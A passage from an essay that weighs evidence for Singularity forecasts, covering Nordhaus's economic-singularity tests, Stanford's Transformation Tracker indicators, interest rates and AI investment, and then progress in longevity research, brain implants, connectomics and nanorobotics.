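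## Would the economy show it in time?

If AI systems did most of the research on their own successors, they could presumably do much other work too, and economic output should eventually rise much faster than it does now. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil was the first public intellectual of his generation to predict radical increases in economic activity from AI and information technology. Output is an attractive test because government statisticians measure it regularly and AI companies don't set the rules for measuring it.

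Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out how an approaching singularity should appear in those statistics. He dates the economic singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, which doubles output in under four years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as 30% a year for the whole world. The two-year doubling that Hanson discussed with the Extropians would be about 41% a year and exceed both thresholds. The American economy grew by 2.2% in the year to the end of 2025.

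### When growth runs away

Cheap computing does not guarantee fast growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, while the economy grew at ordinary rates. Computer output can't replace food, and making almost anything also takes labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus therefore asks how readily producers can use information capital, such as computers and software, in place of other inputs.

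Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 12.5% more machinery per worker. The elasticity is then about 1.25. His model has two inputs, capital and labour, and output grows according to

g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × g(L)

Here g is a yearly growth rate, Y is output, K is the amount of information capital, A is the productivity of each unit of that capital, and L is labour, which in the model also stands for every other input. The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets, α equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital.

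As capital improves, α changes, and the elasticity determines which way. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck, α shrinks towards zero, and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is exactly one, α stays the same and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above one, α climbs towards one and the economy turns into capital producing more capital. Output is then Y = cAK, where c is a constant, and, ignoring wear and tear,

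g(Y) = g(A) + sY/K = g(A) + scA

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Because A keeps rising, the growth rate keeps rising too. Output then follows a double exponential like Kurzweil's, which never reaches infinity at a finite date, so the model can date a singularity only with a threshold such as 20%.

In Nordhaus's main simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also accelerate, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, because labour receives a tiny share of an enormous total. Vinge expected mass technological unemployment as the Singularity approached, but in this model workers keep getting richer until it arrives, so good wages in the 2030s would not be evidence against an approaching Singularity.

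The 70-year figure depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for AI capital that also works here. Capital's income divided by labour's income is proportional to (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where AK/L is effective capital per worker. The simulation crosses 20% growth when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. For the share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of the two incomes has to rise sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. The table shows how much effective capital per worker would have to grow for that to happen, and how long it would take at 15% a year.

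| Elasticity | Growth needed in effective capital per worker | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 360 million-fold | 141 |
| 1.25 | About 7,800-fold | 64 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 38 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 26 |

It would never happen at an elasticity of one or less, and economists disagree about whether the real figure is above one. *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one* (Chilarescu, 2021) cites a 2020 estimate of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy, but also an older comparison of countries in which the richer ones generally had estimates above one.

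The elasticity may also change as machines learn to do more. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour can be complements at any given level of automation, which by the rule above should prevent runaway growth. But output can still become infinite at a finite date, because machines take over more tasks as firms collect data. On this view, a low elasticity measured in 2026 reflects the tasks machines can do then and is a poor guide to the elasticity in 2040.

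The table also starts from a high figure, 40%, which is the share of all capital, including warehouses and lorries. The 10% improvement in the simulation applies only to information capital. If the calculation started from information capital's smaller share, every wait in the table would be longer.

### Six tests

Nordhaus then looked for signs of such a process in American data, mostly up to about 2015.

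| Sign of a singularity | Result | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Ambiguous, because estimates are close to one | No estimate |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative, since it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | No estimate |
| The capital share rises | Positive | 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative, since the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | No estimate |
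| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Productivity speeds up outside the information industries, which would reveal gains that statisticians had missed | Negative | No estimate |

The last test addresses the view of Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that productivity was exploding but official statistics couldn't capture what Silicon Valley made. If statisticians were undercounting improvements in the software and equipment that other industries buy, those industries would seem to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad productivity gain of this kind. The test can't detect free services that people use at home, because other industries don't use them to make what they sell.

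In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson wrote that the data rejected four of the model's six predictions. That slightly overstates the results in the 2017 draft, where three are negative but the fourth, on the elasticity, is only unclear, and the whole model depends on that prediction.

The estimate of a century comes from extending the recent trend in a straight line. The capital share was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so it would reach 80% in about 2100. At the slower pace since 1990, about 0.2 points a year, it would take two centuries. The model's own formula gives a similar result to the first estimate, about 90 years from the same starting pace, if effective capital per worker grows at a constant rate. But both methods assume that the pace of 2000 to 2015 continues. People who expect an early Singularity expect the pace to change, and data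 from before language models existed is little evidence about whether it will.

Nordhaus (2021) reached the same conclusion in the version published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. He calls the conclusion tentative in the opening pages, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, and adds that the tests can give "early warning signs". The simulation probably stayed the same, because the model spreadsheet in his *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) dates from October 2016, although he revised some of the productivity files in 2019.

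*Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the published article, gives the same estimates of a century or more for the two positive tests. It also lists faster wage growth as a sign, but reports that wage growth was slowing. One commenter accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity, but thought they relied on a little short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. He put the chance of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below 50% on economic grounds alone. Another reader thought Nordhaus implied less than 10%, though Nordhaus gave no probability himself.

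### Stanford keeps score

Nordhaus hoped that economists would use his tests to keep a running scoreboard. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now does this every month in its *Transformation Tracker* (2026), which has 12 indicators. It kept three of his tests, for productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. The Lab is looking for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but far quicker.

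It dropped the elasticity because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce. It also dropped productivity growth that the accounts don't record, because nobody regularly publishes figures for it. A measure of this growth is planned for later.

It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. Companies might build up capital before it produces much, but eventually each unit of capital should produce more and more. Nordhaus's own equation supports the second point. Once output is Y = cAK, the ratio of capital to output, K/Y, is 1/(cA), which falls as capital improves. He avoided this problem by counting capital in efficiency units, so that a machine twice as productive counts as two machines. The slow fall he found in the ratio therefore counts against a singularity only if the official figures fully adjust for quality, and the test deserves less weight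 than he gave it.

To judge whether an indicator has changed unusually, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab first fits a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how large deviations from that trend tend to be and how long they last. The Lab then simulates many histories with deviations of similar size and duration. From 2010 onwards, these simulations fluctuate around a flat line at the 2010 level. Finally, the Lab compares the latest year's average with the simulated averages. It counts a value at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. It treats values between the 20th and 80th percentiles as neutral.

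These cut-offs make it possible to work out how many indicators should land in each class if nothing had changed since 2010.

| Evidence | Number expected by chance | Indicators on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | 1.8 | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
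| Neutral | 7.2 | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in labour productivity; growth in energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | None |

If the indicators were independent, chance would produce six or more positive results only about 2% of the time. But they aren't independent, since three of them involve software or computing equipment. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation".

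Both strong results also come from old trends. The capital share and the share of software and R&D have kept rising, and they score highly because the Lab compares them with simulated histories that stay flat after 2010. The Lab chose this method deliberately, since it regards a lasting trend as evidence. That is fair for testing whether the economy is moving in the direction Nordhaus described. But an early date for the Singularity also requires the movement to speed up, and a trend can reach the 95th percentile without speeding up.

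Another weakness of the capital share is that it can rise without automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats a warning by the economist Matthew Rognlie that much of the measured rise in the capital share comes from housing and from markups, the amount by which firms' prices exceed their costs. Owners get a larger share if rents go up or a few large companies face less competition.

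The supply-chain measures look less impressive than the capital share, but they come closer to measuring what an early Singularity would require. They track how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital after subtracting the wages paid by every supplier. At 100%, machines would be making more machines with no paid labour anywhere. In electronics, where one would expect to see this first, the share is flat or falling slightly.

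The ratings barely changed between May and July. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reported no evidence of transformation in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two as of May. An undated edition titled *Takeoff Tracker* has the same totals and differs from the July reading only in rating real interest rates neutral instead of mild.

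### Cheap information, expensive everything else

Some economists doubt that rapid progress in one part of the economy can ever speed up growth in the rest. When a product gets much cheaper, people buy more of it but often spend less on it overall. Its share of the economy then shrinks, so further progress in making it matters less and less. William Baumol called the result a cost disease, in which slow-changing services such as nursing take up a growing share of spending.

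Suppose people spend 10% of their money on information, and its price falls by 30% a year relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between information and other goods is 0.5, information will make up less than 2% of spending after ten years. If it is 1.5, the share will rise to about 40%.

Nordhaus tested this with 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest generally took a slightly smaller share of spending, so demand was inelastic, and this slowed total growth by about 0.1% a year. Six information-related categories together gained share as their prices fell, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them. Elastic demand alone could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so it could not produce runaway growth.

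The best reply is that this argument treats AI as something people buy, like a phone plan. AI that can replace workers also makes other things cheaper, including the nursing and building work that people would otherwise spend the savings on. Once machines can do the work in the slow sectors, productivity there may grow faster too. In Nordhaus's example, cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite, because labour no longer limits output.

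We can therefore conclude little from demand for information alone. It also matters how much machines can do in nursing and construction, where much of the work is physical. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work on a house still needs a carpenter, automating the rest can make building it at most ten times faster.

People may also keep inventing new jobs. Nordhaus describes a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation competes with the creation of tasks that humans do better. Workers keep jobs in the model because new tasks have appeared by the time machines learn the old ones. Nordhaus answers that superintelligent machines would do the work of automation themselves, and could then automate tasks faster than people invent them. He may be right, but his argument assumes superintelligence, so it can't help anyone judge from economic data whether superintelligence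 is coming.

### What lenders and investors expect

Interest rates and investment could change before output does, because they depend on what people expect. If you were confident of being several times richer in ten years, you would have little reason to save now, and borrowers would have to offer you higher interest. Expecting to die in a catastrophe would have the same effect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish formalised this argument in 2025, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites their work as a reason to track real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

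In its simplest form the relation is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their own consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Take ρ as 1%, γ as 1 and normal growth as 2%, which gives a rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 20% for the last two years of a ten-year loan, the yearly rate on that loan would rise to about 6.6%.

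But nobody is certain, and if lenders thought the jump had only a one-in-five chance, the rate would rise from 3% to about 3.6%. Heavy government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy could cause a rise of that size. The Lab's mild result for interest rates is therefore consistent with markets either taking an early singularity fairly seriously or ignoring it. A real rate of 6 or 7% on ten-year government bonds, without a debt crisis to explain it, would be much stronger evidence that markets take an early singularity seriously.

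Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give another reason why interest rates might barely move. In their model, AI raises expected long-run growth to about 7% a year, but it also creates so much uncertainty that people want safe assets more than before. The risk-free rate therefore rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. If they are right, someone who watches only government bonds could miss most of what investors believe about AI.

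Wachter and Wachter's main evidence is corporate spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. For 2027, they estimate $1,090 billion. They then ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to make financial sense.

They assume that a quarter of this capital wears out each year and that the 2022 investment only replaced what wore out, so the original stock was worth $620 billion. The companies are on course to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, which, after allowing for wear, would expand the stock to about 2.7 times its original size. In the model, companies want that much capital only if productivity has risen by the same factor. If half the spending turned out to be a mistake, the factor would be about 1.6.

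A 2.7-fold rise in one small sector adds only about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter suppose a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They call the case where both booms arrive the "singularity" scenario, using the word much more narrowly than Vinge does. This scenario adds 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030 according to their abstract, or about 40 according to their introduction. AI makes up 39% of the economy in this scenario.

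Spread over the four years from 2026, 58 points comes to about 12% a year on top of normal growth, so even in this scenario average growth falls short of Nordhaus's 20% threshold. Growth could pass the threshold briefly if most of it came in the last two years.

The model gives the scenario a 25% chance only because Wachter and Wachter chose 50%, to represent maximum uncertainty, for a figure that can't be estimated from the spending data. They also acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that each company may be building for a market share that not all of them can win. Heavy investment is therefore only a weak sign of an early Singularity.

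### Has productivity started to rise?

Economists can read recent American productivity figures in two ways. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no break from recent levels in labour productivity or total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. But Bontadini and colleagues attribute about half of labour productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017, to making and using software. Software-producing industries make up about 6% of the non-farm economy but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity.

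The two findings are compatible. The Lab compares the latest figures with a history that begins in 1997, during an earlier computer boom, so a modest acceleration can easily stay within the normal range. The acceleration began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have started it. At most, AI may be prolonging a trend that ordinary software began.

Output growth in 2025 is also hard to interpret. According to figures that Wachter and Wachter quote, AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the fourth quarter, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. But building a data centre adds to output even if nobody later does anything useful with it. Evidence that AI has made the economy more productive would have to come from gains among AI customers.

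Bontadini and colleagues explain why those gains may be slow to appear and hard to see. A company has to reorganise its work, retrain people and change how it deals with suppliers before AI helps much. Until then, official statistics will understate the eventual effect. Companies also mostly rent AI through the cloud. Statisticians tend to record the rent as a running cost, so they attribute the equipment and the profit to the seller, even though the customer is using that capital in its own business. And if AI speeds up only tasks that were not holding production back, output may hardly change.

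Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ so much that ordinary statistics can't yet rule out most of them. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. That is about 0.07 points a year, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. If he is right, the statistics for 2031 will look like those for 2019, but they could also look that way if he is wrong and the large gains start in 2032.

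### Flat statistics in 2031

If productivity, output and the supply-chain measures all still look ordinary in 2031, a singularity by 2035 would still be possible if growth could accelerate quickly enough. The table assumes that an AI sector makes up 3% of the economy in 2031 and then doubles its output every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI output (whole economy in 2031 = 100) | Growth of the whole economy |
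|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 6 | 4.9% |
| 2033 | 12 | 7.6% |
| 2034 | 24 | 12.4% |
| 2035 | 48 | 20.5% |

An economy with unremarkable figures in 2031 could therefore pass Nordhaus's threshold four years later. Because the Lab uses one-year averages and statistics are usually published after a delay, there would be even less warning.

This is close to the fastest plausible case, because it assumes that buyers value the last unit of AI output as much as the first. If the price halved each time output doubled, spending on AI would stay at 3% of the total, and the whole economy would grow by about 5% a year without accelerating. The sector would also need chips, power stations and customers who had already reorganised their work. Nordhaus mentions an early reader's objection that businesses took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity, and there is no evidence in the data so far that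 AI customers are much quicker.

The economic history used to argue for hyperbolic growth also gives some reason to take flat growth figures seriously. Davidson notes that world output has accelerated over 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, as do periods of stagnation, and estimated that the recent slow decades should push any singularity back by at least 20 to 40 years. But he also thought population growth may have driven the earlier accelerations. If AI can restore that feedback loop, as Alexander suggested, the recent slow decades are weaker evidence about timing.

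Ordinary productivity growth in 2031 should lower the probability of an early date without ruling it out. Suppose the observer from the worked example thinks growth has a 40% chance of still looking ordinary in 2031 if the Singularity comes by 2035, a 70% chance if it comes between 2036 and 2060, and an 85% chance if it comes later or never. Ordinary growth would then lower her probability of the early date from 20% to 11%, and clearly faster growth would raise it to 40%. Her probability for the middle period, which includes Kurzweil's 2045, would stay at 40% either way.

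The figures would also be weaker evidence about Vinge's Singularity than about Nordhaus's, because a superhuman mind kept in one laboratory by owners afraid to release it would add almost nothing to GDP. The sales and prices of AI services, and wages' share of the cost of making electronics, should change earlier than GDP does, which makes them more useful for judging the outlook for 2035. If AI companies' sales had stopped growing in 2031 and people still did most of the work of making chips and servers, ordinary productivity figures would be much harder to explain as a delay in AI's effects.

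## What can progress in ageing, brain and nanotechnology research show?

For Kurzweil's Singularity to happen in 2045, people have to merge with machines, and economic statistics can't show whether they will be able to. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require a merger, because a machine can design its successor without one. If every brain-implant company closed, Kurzweil's date would be much less plausible, but Good's argument would be unaffected.

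Merging with AI doesn't strictly require people to live longer either. But Kurzweil expects AI and nanotechnology to bring about both, and he predicts that medicine will outpace ageing before the merger happens, so that prediction can be tested first.

### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which remaining life expectancy at a given age rises by at least one year every calendar year. Someone turning 71 would then have a remaining life expectancy at least as long as she had at 70.

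Kurzweil told an audience in 2024 that this would happen by 2029 for people who are "diligent", according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about his ideas. In a lecture in October 2025, about nineteen months later, he gave a date three years later, "roughly 2032", according to MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). He had also claimed in 2009, according to the chapter, that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, but this did not happen.

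In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey estimated that effective rejuvenation treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and might be a hundred. He was still optimistic because the first treatments wouldn't need to be very good. If they extended healthy life by 30%, the first people to benefit would have about 20 more years to wait for better ones.

De Grey also worked out how fast death rates would have to fall. At the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. A simple formula for this is

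risk at age x in year t = A × e^(bx − ct)

Here A is a constant, b is about 0.1, and c is the rate at which medicine and safer living reduce the risk at every age. As a person ages, their risk changes at the rate b − c. It stops rising when c equals b, so escape velocity requires death rates at each age to fall by about 10% a year. If they fall more slowly, life expectancy rises by roughly c/b years per year, so a steady fall of 2% a year would add about 0.2 years, or 73 days, each year.

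Actual gains in Western Europe have been around that level or below it. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions with about 400 million people. The table compares some of its results and an American figure from the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026) with the gain of 365 days a year that escape velocity needs.

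| Population | Yearly gain in life expectancy at birth | Share of escape velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Western European men, 1992 to mid-2000s | About 100 days | 27% |
| Western European women, same period | About 72 days | 20% |
| Western European men, 2018–19 | 55 days | 15% |
| Western European women, 2018–19 | 35 days | 10% |
| Men in the leading tenth of regions, 2010s | 77 days | 21% |
| Women in the leading tenth of regions, 2010s | 44 days | 12% |
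| Americans, 2023–24 | About 220 days | 60% |

Stobbe (2026) attributes the rise in the American figure to the end of the pandemic and to fewer deaths from heart disease, cancer and drug overdoses. *Provisional Data* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025. According to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, the age-adjusted rate in 2025 was 22% lower than in 2021 but only about 4% lower than in 2019. That is a fall of 6% a year since 2021, more than half the rate needed for escape velocity, but only 0.7% a year since 2019. Anyone who claims in the 2030s that death rates are collapsing should also report what happened in the years just before.

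The past pace of improvement will be hard to maintain, let alone multiply. Much of it came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, which are now rare in rich countries. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* reports that life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Even if future improvements in mortality were twice as large as forecast, the rise for people born from 1939 to 2000 would average only 0.32 years per birth year. These forecasts extend past trends, so they can't rule out a new kind of treatment, but they suggest that escape velocity would need one.

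### What death rates could show by 2036

If Kurzweil is right and death rates at every age start falling by 10% a year in 2032, they would be 34% lower by the end of 2035, compared with about 4% lower with an ordinary improvement of 1% a year. Official mortality statistics would clearly show the difference.

Kurzweil, however, says escape velocity will start with the people who take most care of their health. If they made up 5% of the population and started with an average risk of dying, their success would make the percentage fall in the national death rate over those four years only about 1.5 points larger than usual, a difference that a bad influenza season could hide.

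Researchers would have to follow the diligent people themselves. Suppose a study followed 10,000 healthy 70-year-olds with a 1.5% risk of dying in 2032. If they aged normally, their risk would rise by a tenth each year, and about 220 of every 10,000 survivors would die in 2036. At escape velocity, the risk would not rise, and about 150 would die. That difference is too large to be chance, but with 1,000 people it would be 22 deaths against 15, which could easily be luck. The study would also need a similar group without the treatments, since volunteers tend to be healthier than average.

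Even a clear result would not confirm the whole claim. Official life expectancy is the average lifespan of hypothetical people who face this year's death rates at every age. Escape velocity is a claim about real people, whose later years depend on treatments nobody has invented yet. Suppose a group's risk of dying stays at 1% a year from 2032 to 2036 instead of rising. They would live another hundred years on average if it stayed at 1% forever, but would gain at most about four years if normal ageing resumed in 2037. The data up to 2036 would be the same in both cases. Kurzweil also told his 2024 audience that someone there would "absolutely" live to 500, which nobody could confirm until the 2400s.

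De Grey proposed an earlier sign that could be tested within a few years, using mice because their lives are short. Researchers would start treating mice of a long-lived strain two-thirds of the way through their normal lives and triple the time they had left. A mouse that would have died at three would live to five. In 2004 he thought this was very likely within ten years if research received perhaps $100 million a year. More than twenty years later, nobody has reported such a result, though he can blame the delay on funders because his forecast depended on that money. If it still hasn't happened by 2036, it will be hard to believe that a similar result in people is close.

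### Human trials

The most ambitious human trial began in 2026 and targets eyesight. Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first* that Life Biosciences, a Boston company, announced in June that it had treated its first participant by partial reprogramming. A virus carries three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye. With these genes, old cells may behave like young ones without losing their specialised function. The genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. In 2020, the same three genes restored some vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

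The company plans to treat up to 12 people and is mainly testing safety, because reprogramming might turn some cells cancerous. Its chief scientist told Ledford that they were "not looking at whole-body rejuvenation" for now. Success would help people with glaucoma, but it would hardly change the odds of escape velocity in 2032, because most people die of failures elsewhere in the body that repairing one kind of nerve cell would not fix.

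Trials of ordinary drugs have been less dramatic. PEARL, an American trial published in 2025, gave just over a hundred people either low doses of rapamycin, which lengthens the lives of mice, or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug made no clear difference to the main measure, the fat around their internal organs, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle. A year is far too short to show an effect on lifespan. American researchers have designed a trial of the diabetes drug metformin that would follow some 3,000 older people for six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases at once. If it started in 2027, its results would arrive after Kurzweil's date.

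### A phone in the brain

Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s robots "the size of molecules" will enter the brain through the capillaries, without surgery, and connect it to the cloud. He described this connection as "like having a phone, but in your brain". Most of today's brain-computer interfaces are electrodes that surgeons put on or in the brain so that paralysed people can control machines.

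Only hundreds of people worldwide had a brain-computer implant in the spring of 2026, according to NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy*. Elon Musk's company Neuralink had 21 participants in January and more than 30 by November, when it announced permission for a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before an application to sell a device. Its implant is still experimental, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. In China, about 120 people have had an implant for more than a month, according to *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site 科技区角. One Chinese device, which went on sale in March, helps people with spinal injuries grip things by controlling an inflatable glove. Doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it by November.

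The best of these systems already help paralysed people communicate. UC Davis Health (2026) describes Casey Harrell, a man with the paralysing disease ALS, whose implant records from 256 electrodes in an area that controls speech. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. According to Nature Asia, 92% of his sentences were at least mostly correct. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that a different implant, which decodes attempted finger movements, let one person type 22 words a minute with errors in 1.6% of words.

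These speeds are still below that of ordinary talking, which is about 150 words a minute. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of it from context, so Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about five bits a second. Neuralink's figures are calculated differently, from cursor control. Several of its users have reached 8 to 10 bits a second, which Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives as the normal range for a healthy person with a mouse. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 bits a second for the company's implant, but this benchmark measures how much information the hardware can collect, and nobody has yet shown a patient communicating at that rate.

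A brain implant that works as well as a computer mouse gives a paralysed person an ability most people already have. For a merger with machines, an implant would have to give healthy people something they can't get from a screen and keyboard. Faster input may not be enough, since the eyes already send the brain about ten million bits a second and people still can't absorb a book at a glance. Most current implants only read signals from the brain. Kurzweil's version would also have to put thoughts or knowledge into the brain in a form it can use, and nobody knows how to do that.

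Counting connections is another way to gauge how far off a merger is. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Reaching one electrode per neuron would take 24 doublings, or one every nine and a half months to get there by 2045. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 24 doublings would take nearly 170 years. A useful merger presumably wouldn't need to reach every neuron, and Harrell's 256 electrodes work surprisingly well with help from AI. But if thousands of electrodes are enough, surgeons could install them without nanorobots, and healthy volunteers should start to benefit well before 2045.

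Neuralink wants to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031, according to documents that NDTV cites. Reaching that target with paralysed patients would show that the surgery had become routine, but it would be much better evidence for Kurzweil's view if a few hundred healthy engineers worked better with an implant than with a laptop.

### Maps of brains

Some transhumanists hope to copy a mind into a computer, a process called whole brain emulation. It would begin with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. To make one, researchers usually preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each cell from slice to slice.

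In 2024 the international FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, after recording the activity of many of the same cells while the mouse watched videos.

| Brain or sample | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | 302 | Several thousand |
| Whole fruit fly brain, 2024 | About 139,000 | About 50 million |
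| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | About 84,000 | About 520 million |
| Whole human brain, not mapped | About 86 billion | About 100 trillion or more |

The human brain has roughly 620,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and about 1.2 million times the volume of the mouse sample. The mouse images filled about 1.6 million gigabytes, so a human brain imaged at the same resolution would need nearly two trillion. The largest complete map grew about 460-fold in the 38 years between the worm and the fly, doubling every 4.3 years. If that continued, a human map would arrive around 2107. This projection rests on only two maps, and automatic tracing has recently become much faster. Still, a human map by 2045 would require a doubling nearly every year, which is about how fast Kurzweil believed in 2005 that brain scanning was improving.

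By 2036 a map of a whole mouse brain, about 500 times the size of the 2025 sample, seems a more realistic goal. That would still not be a working copy. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years, but nobody has produced a simulation that does everything the worm does, partly because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the brain change its behaviour. Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used its wiring to build a computer model with very simple artificial neurons, and the model correctly predicted many of the cells involved when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed.

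A useful test of brain copying would be to train a mouse, map its brain, and check whether a simulation reproduces what that mouse learned. Kurzweil's forecast for this decade is much easier to meet. Mediafax reports that he expects digital copies of individual people, called "You 2", based on the messages, photographs and videos they leave behind. He has kept 50 boxes of his late father's belongings for a similar purpose. A language model might well imitate his father convincingly by 2030, but it would do so by copying his father's writing, which wouldn't show whether anyone can copy a brain.

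### Robots small enough for a capillary

A capillary is 5 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre wide, about the width of a red blood cell. Kurzweil's robots would have to fit through it, find their places, detect and influence nearby neurons, and communicate with a computer outside the skull. They would have to do all this for years without blocking blood flow or provoking the immune system.

So far, engineers have achieved the necessary size and the ability to compute only in separate devices. In 2018 a Chinese and American team treated tumours in mice with sheets of DNA folded into tubes less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre long. Each tube opened when it met a molecule found on the tumour's blood vessels, exposing an enzyme that clotted the blood and cut off the tumour's supply. These tubes are often called nanorobots, but they have no power source or radio, and they are programmed only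 to open once.

In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented swimming robots with a processor, a temperature sensor and solar cells. The robots measure about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres and would have to be about 40 times narrower to pass through a capillary. They also run on light, which they would lack inside the skull. Each robot uses roughly 75 billionths of a watt, so one for every thousand neurons would require more than 6 watts in total. That is about a third of the power the brain itself uses, and all of it would end up as heat.

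Synchron, an American company, has come closest to Kurzweil's route into the brain. It passes an electrode mesh through the jugular vein into a blood vessel on top of the brain, without opening the skull. NDTV reports that 10 people have tried it. But the vessel is much wider than a capillary, and the device reads signals from only one place.

Building robots by the billion is a separate problem, for which many transhumanists rely on the ideas of the American engineer Eric Drexler. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules meet by chance. An assembler could also copy itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, one assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler later favoured fixed factories, which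 would be safer because they couldn't spread.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following instructions. Ribosomes prove that molecules can build other molecules to a plan, but they work only in water and with a small set of parts, while Drexler wanted hard materials such as diamond.

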